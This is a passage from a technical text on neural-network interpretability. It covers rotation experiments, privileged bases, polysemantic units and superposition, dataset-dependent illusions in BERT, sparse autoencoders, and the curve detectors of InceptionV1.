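The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original. Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes step by step from their original position to that of $Q$, and the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew. Matches might disappear because each new axis is a mixture of all 256 units. The squares of the weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and a unit that responds to lamps contributes only a little to any new axis.

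The rotation did not affect what the network could do. The original network computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is all the layers after conv5. A network that receives the rotated activations $r=Qf(x)$ can produce exactly the same output by computing $g(Q^{\mathsf T}r)$, where $Q^{\mathsf T}$ undoes the rotation. In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn to use rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to pool5 and retrained the three layers after it. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and to 51.7 per cent with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost concepts, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

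This is good evidence that the units are special in these networks. The original and rotated layers carry the same information and place the same images close together. If that closeness alone explained the matches, the rotated axes should have matched about as many concepts as the units did.

This result conflicts less with Szegedy and colleagues' than it seems to, because the two teams judged coherence differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest values. Bau and colleagues measured overlap with labelled areas across a whole dataset, and counted only concepts on their list. A direction can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose top patches consistently contain heads, although its overlap score is lower than that of the best single unit for heads. The rotation experiment thus supports inspecting units,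 but it doesn't make a coherent grid stronger evidence. Neither team asked viewers to compare grids from units with grids from random directions without knowing which was which.

### Why the ReLU makes a difference

The units' axes most likely differ from all others because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Suppose two images give a pair of units the values (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). After the ReLU they are (0, 1) and (0, 2), which are still different. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before the ReLU changes the original values to (−1.41, 0) and (−2.83, 0). The ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference.

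Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, found that the only changes of axes before a ReLU that a later layer can always undo are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. From this they predicted that single units would lose their advantage in layers without a ReLU, and they repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a ReLU after each block of layers. The second was a version without those ReLUs. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that has no activation function at that point.

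| Network | ReLU after the block | Share of units matching a concept after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer matching units before any rotation. For such layers, there is much less reason to make a grid for each unit, since a random mixture of units would match a concept at least as often as a single unit.

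Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how rotating a layer's values before the ReLU affects accuracy. They used a small convolutional network that correctly classified 92 per cent of images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's values, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Accuracy dropped about as much as if they had frozen those layers with random weights. Bau and colleagues saw no such drop because they rotated after the ReLU, where the next layer can undo the rotation.

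A theoretical result may explain why training would align concepts with units. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that a few independent variables produce the images. They prove that each unit of the best network will encode exactly one variable if activations cannot be negative, the training favours small activations and there are equal numbers of units and variables. In simulations, networks with and without a final ReLU both recovered the variables as mixtures, but only those with the ReLU gave each variable its own unit. The proof also makes assumptions about how the variables are distributed, and Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that real data rarely satisfy them exactly.

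A ReLU does not guarantee readable units, however. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, to an AlexNet that already had ReLUs. The number of matched concepts fell considerably, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but did not test this.

### Looking for the same units in other networks

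Training several networks separately and comparing them also tests whether units are special. If the axes are arbitrary, two networks might arrange images in the same way but divide the space along different axes. *Soft Matching Distance* calls this the arbitrary basis hypothesis. It calls the alternative, that separate networks arrive at similar units, the convergent basis hypothesis. The test doesn't require a list of concepts or a person to judge the images.

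*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that units in networks with different designs and training images align more closely than expected by chance. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found the same for networks with different training objectives, and between networks and brains. The usual test pairs each unit in one network with the most strongly correlated unit in the other, measures the correlation on new stimuli, and repeats this after rotating one network's axes. A drop in correlation shows that the original axes are not interchangeable with the rotated ones.

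de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, write that the units of convolutional networks come close to the best alignment that any rotation could achieve. Language models fall well short of it. In their own tests on language models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. They also point out that an axis can recur in many networks without corresponding to anything people can name.

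Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They trained pairs of networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then looked for the reordering of units that made each pair most alike. The match was far from perfect and hardly improved in wider networks. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. This contradicts the other results less directly than it may appear to. Brown and colleagues asked whether training leads to one unique set of units, with untrained networks as the baseline, while Khosla and colleagues asked whether the units align better than other axes. Units can align better than other axes and still differ a good deal between networks.

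Only some units may recur in different networks. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted Rosetta Neurons, pairs of units in two networks that are each other's closest match. They found few pairs in untrained networks. In trained ones, the number of pairs grew in proportion to the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units would have only about four times as many matched units, so their share would fall by about 60 per cent.

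Dravid and colleagues then gave the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit, with the activation maps, and asked whether the images showed a single coherent feature. In larger networks, GPT-5.4 classified more of the matched units as coherent and fewer of the unmatched ones. These networks were vision transformers, which mostly don't use convolution, so the trend may not hold for the networks in the earlier experiments. Zhou and Klindt tested two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and two transformers. For each unit, they compared an automated interpretability score with the unit's highest correlation with any unit in another network. The two measures were positively related for all twelve ordered pairs of networks.

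*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that single units in two networks must agree if the networks are small enough for a sufficiently hard task and their adjacent layers agree up to a linear transformation. Large networks usually have more units than they need, so the theorem may not apply to most of their units.

### Better than random, but perhaps not the best

Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, conclude that principal components, rather than single units, should be the primary unit of analysis. Principal components are mixtures of units, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variation in activations as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Chen and Bonner tracked both components and units while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The first components were almost fully developed after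 one pass through the training images, while some later ones kept changing until the end of training. Single units showed no clear division into those that developed early and those that developed late.

Their evidence is about the order in which features develop, though, and a component that develops early need not match anything a person could name. It doesn't overturn the well-established finding that units in several convolutional networks with ReLUs match named concepts better than random mixtures do. But random mixtures are a weak baseline. Fong and Vedaldi had already found that most concepts need several filters, and researchers now also train sparse autoencoders, which learn directions meant to be easier to interpret than the units. It is therefore still unclear whether single units are the best thing to inspect, even in layers where they clearly do better than random mixtures.

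## Units with more than one preference

Some units respond strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of image. A top-k grid may show this, as it did for the R-CNN unit whose top regions included both dog faces and arrays of dots. But it may also show only one kind, and then it looks just like the grid of a unit with a single preference.

### How a small difference in score can hide half the images

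In a hypothetical example, a unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The probe dataset has 200 photographs of each, and all its other images score below 5. The cat faces score 10.00, 9.98, 9.96 and so on down to 6.02. The scores for the car fronts fall in the same steps of 0.02, from 9.79 to 5.81. On average, a car front scores only 2.6 per cent lower than a cat face.

| Images in the grid | Cat faces | Car fronts |
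|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 25 | 18 | 7 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 |

Eleven cat images activate the unit more strongly than any car image does. Anyone who saw only the top nine images would label the unit "cat face", although half of the images that activate it strongly show cars.

A larger grid solves the problem here, but the size needed depends on the gap between the two kinds' scores. If the best car scored 9.01, about 10 per cent below the best cat, it would rank 51st. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the usual nine images may reflect only one of many types of feature that a unit prefers.

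A unit can also have one broad preference instead of several separate ones. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* gives the example of complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. In one model of such a cell, every position of the bands produces more than 80 per cent of the maximum response, but one position produces slightly more than the rest. A search for the maximum finds only that position, so it doesn't show that the cell responds strongly to all of them, which distinguishes it from simpler cells.

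The paper then synthesised sets of images for units in VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16, optimising each set for both high activation and differences between its images. In one layer, the smallest difference between any two images in a set could grow at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while the average activation stayed above 90 per cent of the maximum. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the background colour or line angle.

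### Sorting a unit's images into facets

Another way to find a hidden preference is to group a unit's images by similarity and look at each group. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, did this for a network much like AlexNet and synthesised one image per group. They call the different kinds of image that activate a unit its facets. For a hidden unit, they proceeded as follows:

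1. Take the 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set that most activate the unit, which is the top 2 per cent.
2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer for each image. In a fully connected layer, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Shorten each list to 50 numbers with principal components, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a plane.
4. Divide the points on the plane into clusters with k-means, which looks for a chosen number of centres and assigns every point to the nearest one.
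5. Average the 15 images closest to each centre.
6. Use each average as the starting point for activation maximisation, instead of random pixels.

For output units, which each stand for one class, they clustered all of the roughly 1,300 training images of that class into ten groups, using activations from fc7. These are some of the facets they found:

| Output unit | Facets |
|---|---|
| Grocery store | Rows of produce; a scene with a cashier; the shop front seen from the car park |
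| Bell pepper | A single red pepper on white; several red peppers; yellow peppers; green peppers on the plant |
| Cinema | Rows of seats and a stage; the façade by day or night |
| Pool table | Balls on green felt in close-up; a table on a white background; tables in dark rooms |

If the top nine images for the grocery-store unit all showed rows of fruit, a viewer would probably not guess that the unit also responds to shop fronts.

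K-means produces as many clusters as the researcher specifies, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many facets a unit has. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and describe finding the true one as an open problem. For the output units, the clusters also reflect how people photograph peppers or shops, whether or not the unit responds to each kind of image separately. The synthesis step offers a partial check. When Nguyen and colleagues started it from a picture of a stuffed pepper, the result turned into a whole pepper. One explanation they suggest is that the network never learned to associate the stuffing with bell peppers.

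Nguyen and colleagues saw no clear facets in the hidden layers conv1 and conv2. From conv3 onwards, the facets of a unit differed in pose and colour, and in later layers in the number and kind of objects. Some units in the fully connected layers seemed to mix very different things. The 15 top images of one fc6 unit included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest calling it a "something underwater" unit. It might also simply respond to blue water, as Zeiler and Fergus's unit seemed to respond to grass. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether such units really combine several concepts or the clusters were impure, even after trying the deconvnet and another projection method.

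### Cat faces and car fronts in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "polysemantic" only for units that respond to several unrelated things. Its example is a unit in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, that responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to red and green peppers still has one preference that people can name.

Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to cat faces and car fronts separately, rather than to something they share, such as two round, shiny shapes side by side. Their synthetic images for the unit showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as recognisably different things. This is better evidence than a grid of photographs, since everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the activation or satisfied the added constraints. But they judged the images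 by eye, so the unit could still be responding to a shared feature that nobody has thought of.

The paper contrasts this unit with one that responds to dogs' heads facing either way. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate units and then combines them. The combined unit has two facets, but "dog's head" describes both.

InceptionV1 also provided a clue to why polysemantic units exist. One of its middle layers has a car unit, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and believe it lets a layer represent more features than it has units. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially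 with $n$.

Here is an invented layer that stores three features in two units. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the activations of the two units. The next layer can recover the features with these formulas:

$$\text{dog}=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1-u_2),\qquad \text{boat}=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2-u_1),\qquad \text{car}=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1).$$

| Image | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Dog | Boat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
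| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dog in a boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct, so the network can distinguish all three things. With enough photographs of dogs, the grid for the first unit would show only dogs, because cars activate the unit to just 0.7. But that unit is also necessary for recognising cars. In the last row, the network misclassifies a dog in a boat as a car. Such mistakes are tolerable only if the features seldom appear together.

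In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks whose polysemantic units they could fully explain. These units arose because the networks stored additional sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is an explanation of polysemantic units, not another name for them. If a layer has more features than units, some units must carry more than one feature. But units can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. A layer with two units and two features could store each feature as a mixture of both units, and both units would then respond to both features.

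### One BERT neuron and three collections of text

The probe dataset also influences which preference a grid shows. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, demonstrated this on a language model. BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers in its final layer. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and ranked sentences by it, just as others rank photographs. For neuron 221, they got different results from three collections:

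| Collection | Sentences | What the quoted top sentences share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | 198,085 | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

With only the first collection, a researcher could easily have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs.

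To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia, and labelled sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, the ten that most activated a random mixture of neurons, or ten random sentences. Two people read each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

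| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both readers found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random mixture | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the patterns were therefore real properties of the top sentences, but they changed with the collection. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

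Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ between them. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, which can make the top ten sentences look coherent. The same effect can make the top images for random mixtures of units in an image network look coherent. Third, some readers see patterns more readily than others. Individual readers averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

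The neurons' activation was still related to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. But only 1.9 per cent of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, so most of these relationships hold only in some kinds of text.

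This does not prove that neuron 221 has three separate preferences. Random mixtures gave patterns as often as neurons did, so the result may reflect how BERT arranges sentences more than it reflects single neurons. The finding also may not carry over unchanged to image networks. Values in BERT's final layer can be negative, whereas those of most convolutional units in this reference have passed through a ReLU, which gives single units a special role.

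### Changing the photographs

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same illusion in images. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a closely related experiment, in which 60 of 123 units got very different names when the probe dataset was switched. However, Network Dissection assigned those names, and nobody compared grids of top images.

The same researchers also tested directions in the activation space. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" or "box", they used labelled photographs to find a direction that separates images with the concept from images without it, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. Most of the directions separated these images well in the dataset they came from. But the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. As in BERT, a direction with a clear meaning for one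 dataset may not be the best one for another.

The choice of photographs could reverse the label given to the invented cat-and-car unit. Suppose the probe dataset consists of street scenes and contains all 200 car fronts, but only five of the 200 cat faces, picked at random. The ninth-best car scores 9.63, and 19 of the original cats score higher. The chance that none of those 19 is among the five is about 60 per cent. If none is, the top nine images all show cars, even though the unit still slightly prefers cats.

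One remedy is to make a separate grid for each of several datasets. Merging the datasets is less useful, because the images with the highest activations may all come from the same one. In 62 per cent of the comparisons between two collections in the BERT experiment, the top ten sentences from one collection all had higher activations than any from the other, so a merged top ten would have left out the second collection.

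In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured how labels vary with the images that happen to be in a sample, which is a smaller source of variation. They made 100 new probe datasets by drawing images at random from an existing one, with repeats allowed, and labelled units of a ResNet-50 on each. They then gave each unit a set of candidate labels instead of a single one, adding the most frequent labels until the set covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which chooses words using a model trained to match pictures with captions.

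Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. But the proof assumes that one label on the list fits the unit clearly better than all the others, which may not be true of a polysemantic unit. Resampling the same photographs also can't reveal a preference for something that none of them shows.

Someone with access to the network can also deliberately change a unit's top images by altering the network instead of the photographs.

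### Splitting units with sparse autoencoders

Larger grids, clusters and additional datasets show more of what a unit responds to, but the unit still has more than one preference. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, on the activations of one layer without changing the original network. It represents those activations with more features than the layer has units, and only a few of these features are active at a time.

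Let $v$ be the list of activations in a layer. An encoder turns it into a list of features $f$, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original activations from the features:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}f+b.$$

Training adjusts the weights in $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to make this sum small:

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

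The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it use fewer. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest features for each input.

The three formulas for dogs, boats and cars form an encoder of this kind, with three features for two units. For the car, the decoder would multiply the feature's value of 0.4 by 1.75 for each unit, which gives back the original 0.7 for both. Researchers can then make a top-k grid for each feature, and the car feature's grid would show the cars that were missing from the first unit's grid.

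In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. One polysemantic unit, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that responded to both. As Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the mixed feature grew weaker and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the mixed feature was a flaw of the autoencoder. Another unit, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Gorton believes these examples are representative but did not test this systematically.

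### How readable the features are in image models

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured the improvement in CLIP, the image-caption matching model that CLIP-Dissect uses. A unit's monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted toward pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A second image model computes the similarity. The table gives the highest score in each layer for one type of autoencoder.

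| Layer of CLIP | Original units | Autoencoder with as many features as units | Autoencoder with 64 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Last | 0.01 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Even an autoencoder with no more features than units did far better than the units, so sparsity helps by itself. The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people saw the top images of two units or features and chose the more focused set. They agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time overall, 56 per cent when the two scores were close and 94 per cent when they were far apart.

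The table probably shows a larger contrast than a viewer would notice in the grids. The calculation rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If a unit's values spread around a middle level, an ordinary image still has a weight of about a half, and the score mostly reflects how similar random photographs are to each other. A feature that is zero for most images avoids this because those images get no weight. The table also shows only the best feature in each layer, and a feature that responds to just a few nearly identical photographs would score close to 1 without representing anything general.

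In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could interpret autoencoder features from six image models. Participants saw the nine images that activated a feature most, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, scoring 50 for a spot with average activation and 100 for the most active spot. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers calculated how similar the descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

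| Model | Score for location | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People predicted the location well above chance for every model, but they were most confident about DINOv2's features, which scored lowest on both location and agreement. Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for classifying particular images, so an average feature may be harder to interpret.

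Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They gave a language model captions for small patches of a feature's top images, along with the activation in each patch, and asked it to name the feature. The model then used that name to predict the activations in other images, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. Over 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some of the low scores may be due to captions that omit what the feature responds to. A check against human ratings gave a correlation of 0.62, but it used only 14 images, and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

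Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated monosemanticity scores, which averaged at most 0.106, compared with values near 1 for the best features in CLIP. They trained their autoencoders on patches instead of whole images, which may explain part of the difference. Features with higher monosemanticity scores were not reliably easier for the language model to predict, at least when averaged over each combination, so whether a feature counts as readable depends partly on the measure.

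All of these figures for 2025 and 2026 come from vision transformers. For InceptionV1, *The Missing Curve Detectors* gives selected examples, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists larger-scale automated interpretation of the network as future work.

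## Checking a reading against weaker responses: a face unit and the curve detectors

A sparse autoencoder replaces a unit with other features. A simpler way to check a label is to keep the unit and see how it responds to images that activate it less strongly than the top ones. Researchers did this informally for a face unit in 2015 and in much more detail for a group of curve detectors in 2020.

### A face unit in front of a webcam

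In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) examined a network nearly identical to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, none of which is "face". Channel 151 in its fifth convolutional layer responded to human faces, but also to the face of a cat and the faces in a photograph of lions. The nine images that activated the channel most all showed human faces, so most viewers would call it a human-face detector from those images alone.

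They noticed this with a program that runs the network on live webcam video or on any picture the user loads. The program displays all 256 activation maps of the layer at once, as greyscale images of 13 by 13 pixels. If the user selects a channel, its map appears enlarged next to its top nine patches, their deconvnet projections and nine synthetic images. The enlarged map shows that the active spot lies on the cat's face and not on the background. The user can then move closer, turn around or cover part of the scene, and watch the map change. These tests show that the face unit tolerates changes in scale, pose, lighting and context. Hubel and Wiesel worked in a similar way, choosing each stimulus based on the last response.

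The top nine images for channel 2 of the same layer were all dog faces, but the channel also had a more surprising response to the flowers on a blanket in the camera picture. The synthetic images hinted at flowers, but the top nine images and their projections contained none. For channel 111, the camera result was consistent with the top nine images, which were all cats. The channel responded strongly to the cat on camera.

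The cat and the lions only broaden the face unit's label from "human face" to "face", whereas the flowers suggest that channel 2 has a second, unrelated preference. Yosinski and colleagues did not report how strongly either unit responded to these things compared with its top images. A live webcam test also covers only what happens to be in front of the camera, so it can show that a label is too narrow but cannot establish that it is right. Without that blanket, they might never have found the response to flowers.

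### What the top images of the curve detectors suggested

For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months testing ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. The images that most activated each unit contained curved lines or edges, and each unit preferred a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give the radius of the curves as about 60 pixels. Researchers disagreed about whether units track features that people can name, and Cammarata and colleagues thought curves were a good test case because they are easy to draw and the units are only a few layers from the pixels.

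Much of the work concerns one unit, 3b:379. Many of the images that activated it most showed clocks, so labels other than "curve" were possible. Here are some of them, with a test for each.

| Alternative reading | Test | Expected result if it were right |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | Draw a plain curve | Little activation |
| A colour or even texture that the top images share | Rotate the photographs | Activation stays about the same |
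| Any shape with the right orientation | Draw angles | About as much activation as for curves |
| Curves and something unrelated | Sample images from every activation level | A second kind of image below the top |

Any of these results would have refuted the claim that the unit detects curves and nothing else. Cammarata and colleagues ran all four tests.

### Eight hundred images, labelled by hand

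The team first looked at the unit's values before the ReLU, which show how close the unit is to becoming active as well as how active it is. The average was about −200, and only 11 per cent of the values were positive. The team then picked random images from different activation levels and arranged them in order.

| Value before the ReLU | What the images mostly showed |
|---|---|
| Highest | Curves like the one in the unit's synthetic image |
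| Slightly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Most negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The images change gradually, and no unrelated kind of image appears at the lower levels. To check this impression, Nick Cammarata drew the same number of images at random from each 100-unit band of activation, so that strong activations, which are rare, were well represented. Without seeing the activations, he then sorted the images, more than 800 in all, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation.

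Many images that activated the unit still ended up outside the two groups of suitable curves. To find out why, the team looked at the layer below. The value of 3b:379 before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in that layer, so each lower unit contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. For each image, the team synthesised a picture that would activate the largest contributors, and many of these pictures showed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. After looking at so many curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

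This explanation is plausible, but it can be used to explain away some of the hypothesis's apparent failures. The main contributors are simpler curve and line detectors, so the synthesised picture may still show a curve even when one of them responds to something that isn't a curve. The labels also come from a single person who knew the hypothesis. Labels from a second person who saw only the photographs would have made the result more convincing.

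### Why weak activations can matter

Strong activations of 3b:379 are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of how often each value occurs. Most of the images that Cammarata would label as curves activate it weakly or not at all, at least partly because of labelling errors. Suppose that one position in 10,000 contains a clear curve, and that a labeller wrongly sees curves in 1 per cent of the others. About 100 of every 101 positions labelled as curves would then be mistakes, and even a perfect detector would seem to miss nearly all of the labelled curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore did not calculate precision and recall, the measures that Agrawal and colleagues had used.

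They instead weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's average output, which is the activation multiplied by how often it occurs. The next layer adds up weighted activations, so many weak ones can have a larger total effect than a few strong ones. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the output of 3b:379. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. But 45 per cent is a large share, and the labels alone do not rule out a weak second preference as the source of some of it.

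The positive values of 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution, which makes it possible to estimate how much the top contributes. In such a distribution, the strongest fraction $q$ of the positive values makes up a fraction

$$q\,(1-\ln q)$$

of their sum. The top 2 per cent therefore contribute 9.8 per cent, and the top 10 per cent contribute 33 per cent. These figures are close to the 10.2 and 31.4 per cent that Oikarinen and Weng found for the same fractions of images, though the match may be partly luck, because they measured the effect of removing units from a different network.

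Strong activations may still matter more than this sum suggests, for example if the next step is max pooling.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

A tuning curve is a graph of a unit's activation against one property of the stimulus. To make one for orientation, the team rotated photographs that activated the curve detectors and recorded the responses of all ten units. Each unit's activation followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked at its preferred orientation, and as one unit became inactive, the next became active. Rotating a photograph doesn't change its colours or subject, so neither can explain why different units respond at different orientations.

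The radius and angle of curves in photographs are not known, so the team also drew curves and varied both. Some simple drawings activated 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Since these drawings contain no clocks, this is strong evidence against the clock reading. The unit responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations, which was wider for tight curves than for shallow ones. A tight curve turns through more directions, so part of it matches the unit's preferred orientation at more rotations. Further drawings confirmed that colour and filling in the shape made little difference.

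The unit also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, which could mean that it detects any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the team drew angles. The angles closest in shape to the unit's preferred curve activated it most. Others activated it mainly when one arm lined up with part of that curve. As the team rounded the corner of the angle, the activation rose with each step. These results fit a curve detector that responds weakly to parts of a curve.

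In the drawings, barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A low activation for one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the unit does not respond to what the photograph shows.

Drawings can also mislead, as with unit 4a:406 in the next layer. It responded to drawn curves that faced upwards and to curves at two other angles, which was hard to explain. But the dataset photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the team considers it a detector of tilted circles.

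The ten tuning curves leave some gaps between orientations. Gorton repeated the test on features from a sparse autoencoder, using the same kind of drawings. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the detector

None of these tests covers every possible image. The weights are the same for all images, so they offer a different kind of check. The ten units take their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer below. Olah and colleagues examined the 5-by-5 grid of weights that connects one of these simpler curve detectors to a mixed3b unit with the same orientation. The large positive weights form a curve, so the unit becomes more active when the simpler detector responds to a piece of curve at each point along that shape. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation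 have negative weights at the same points. The pattern rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

If the unit had a second preference, it might have another group of large positive weights from detectors of something else. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, although they do not understand the role of many small weights. Their grids also combine two successive convolutions into one, ignoring a ReLU between them.

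For the last test, Olah built curve detectors by hand. Rohin Shah explains in the *Alignment Newsletter* that Olah chose the weights without looking at those of the original network, using the method that the team believed it had found. Edge detectors feed into line detectors and simple curve detectors, which feed into the final curve detectors. The replacement has about 50,000 parameters, but many belong to rotated copies of the same pattern, so a person has to understand only about a fiftieth as much. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) finds that the artificial units approximate the originals on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

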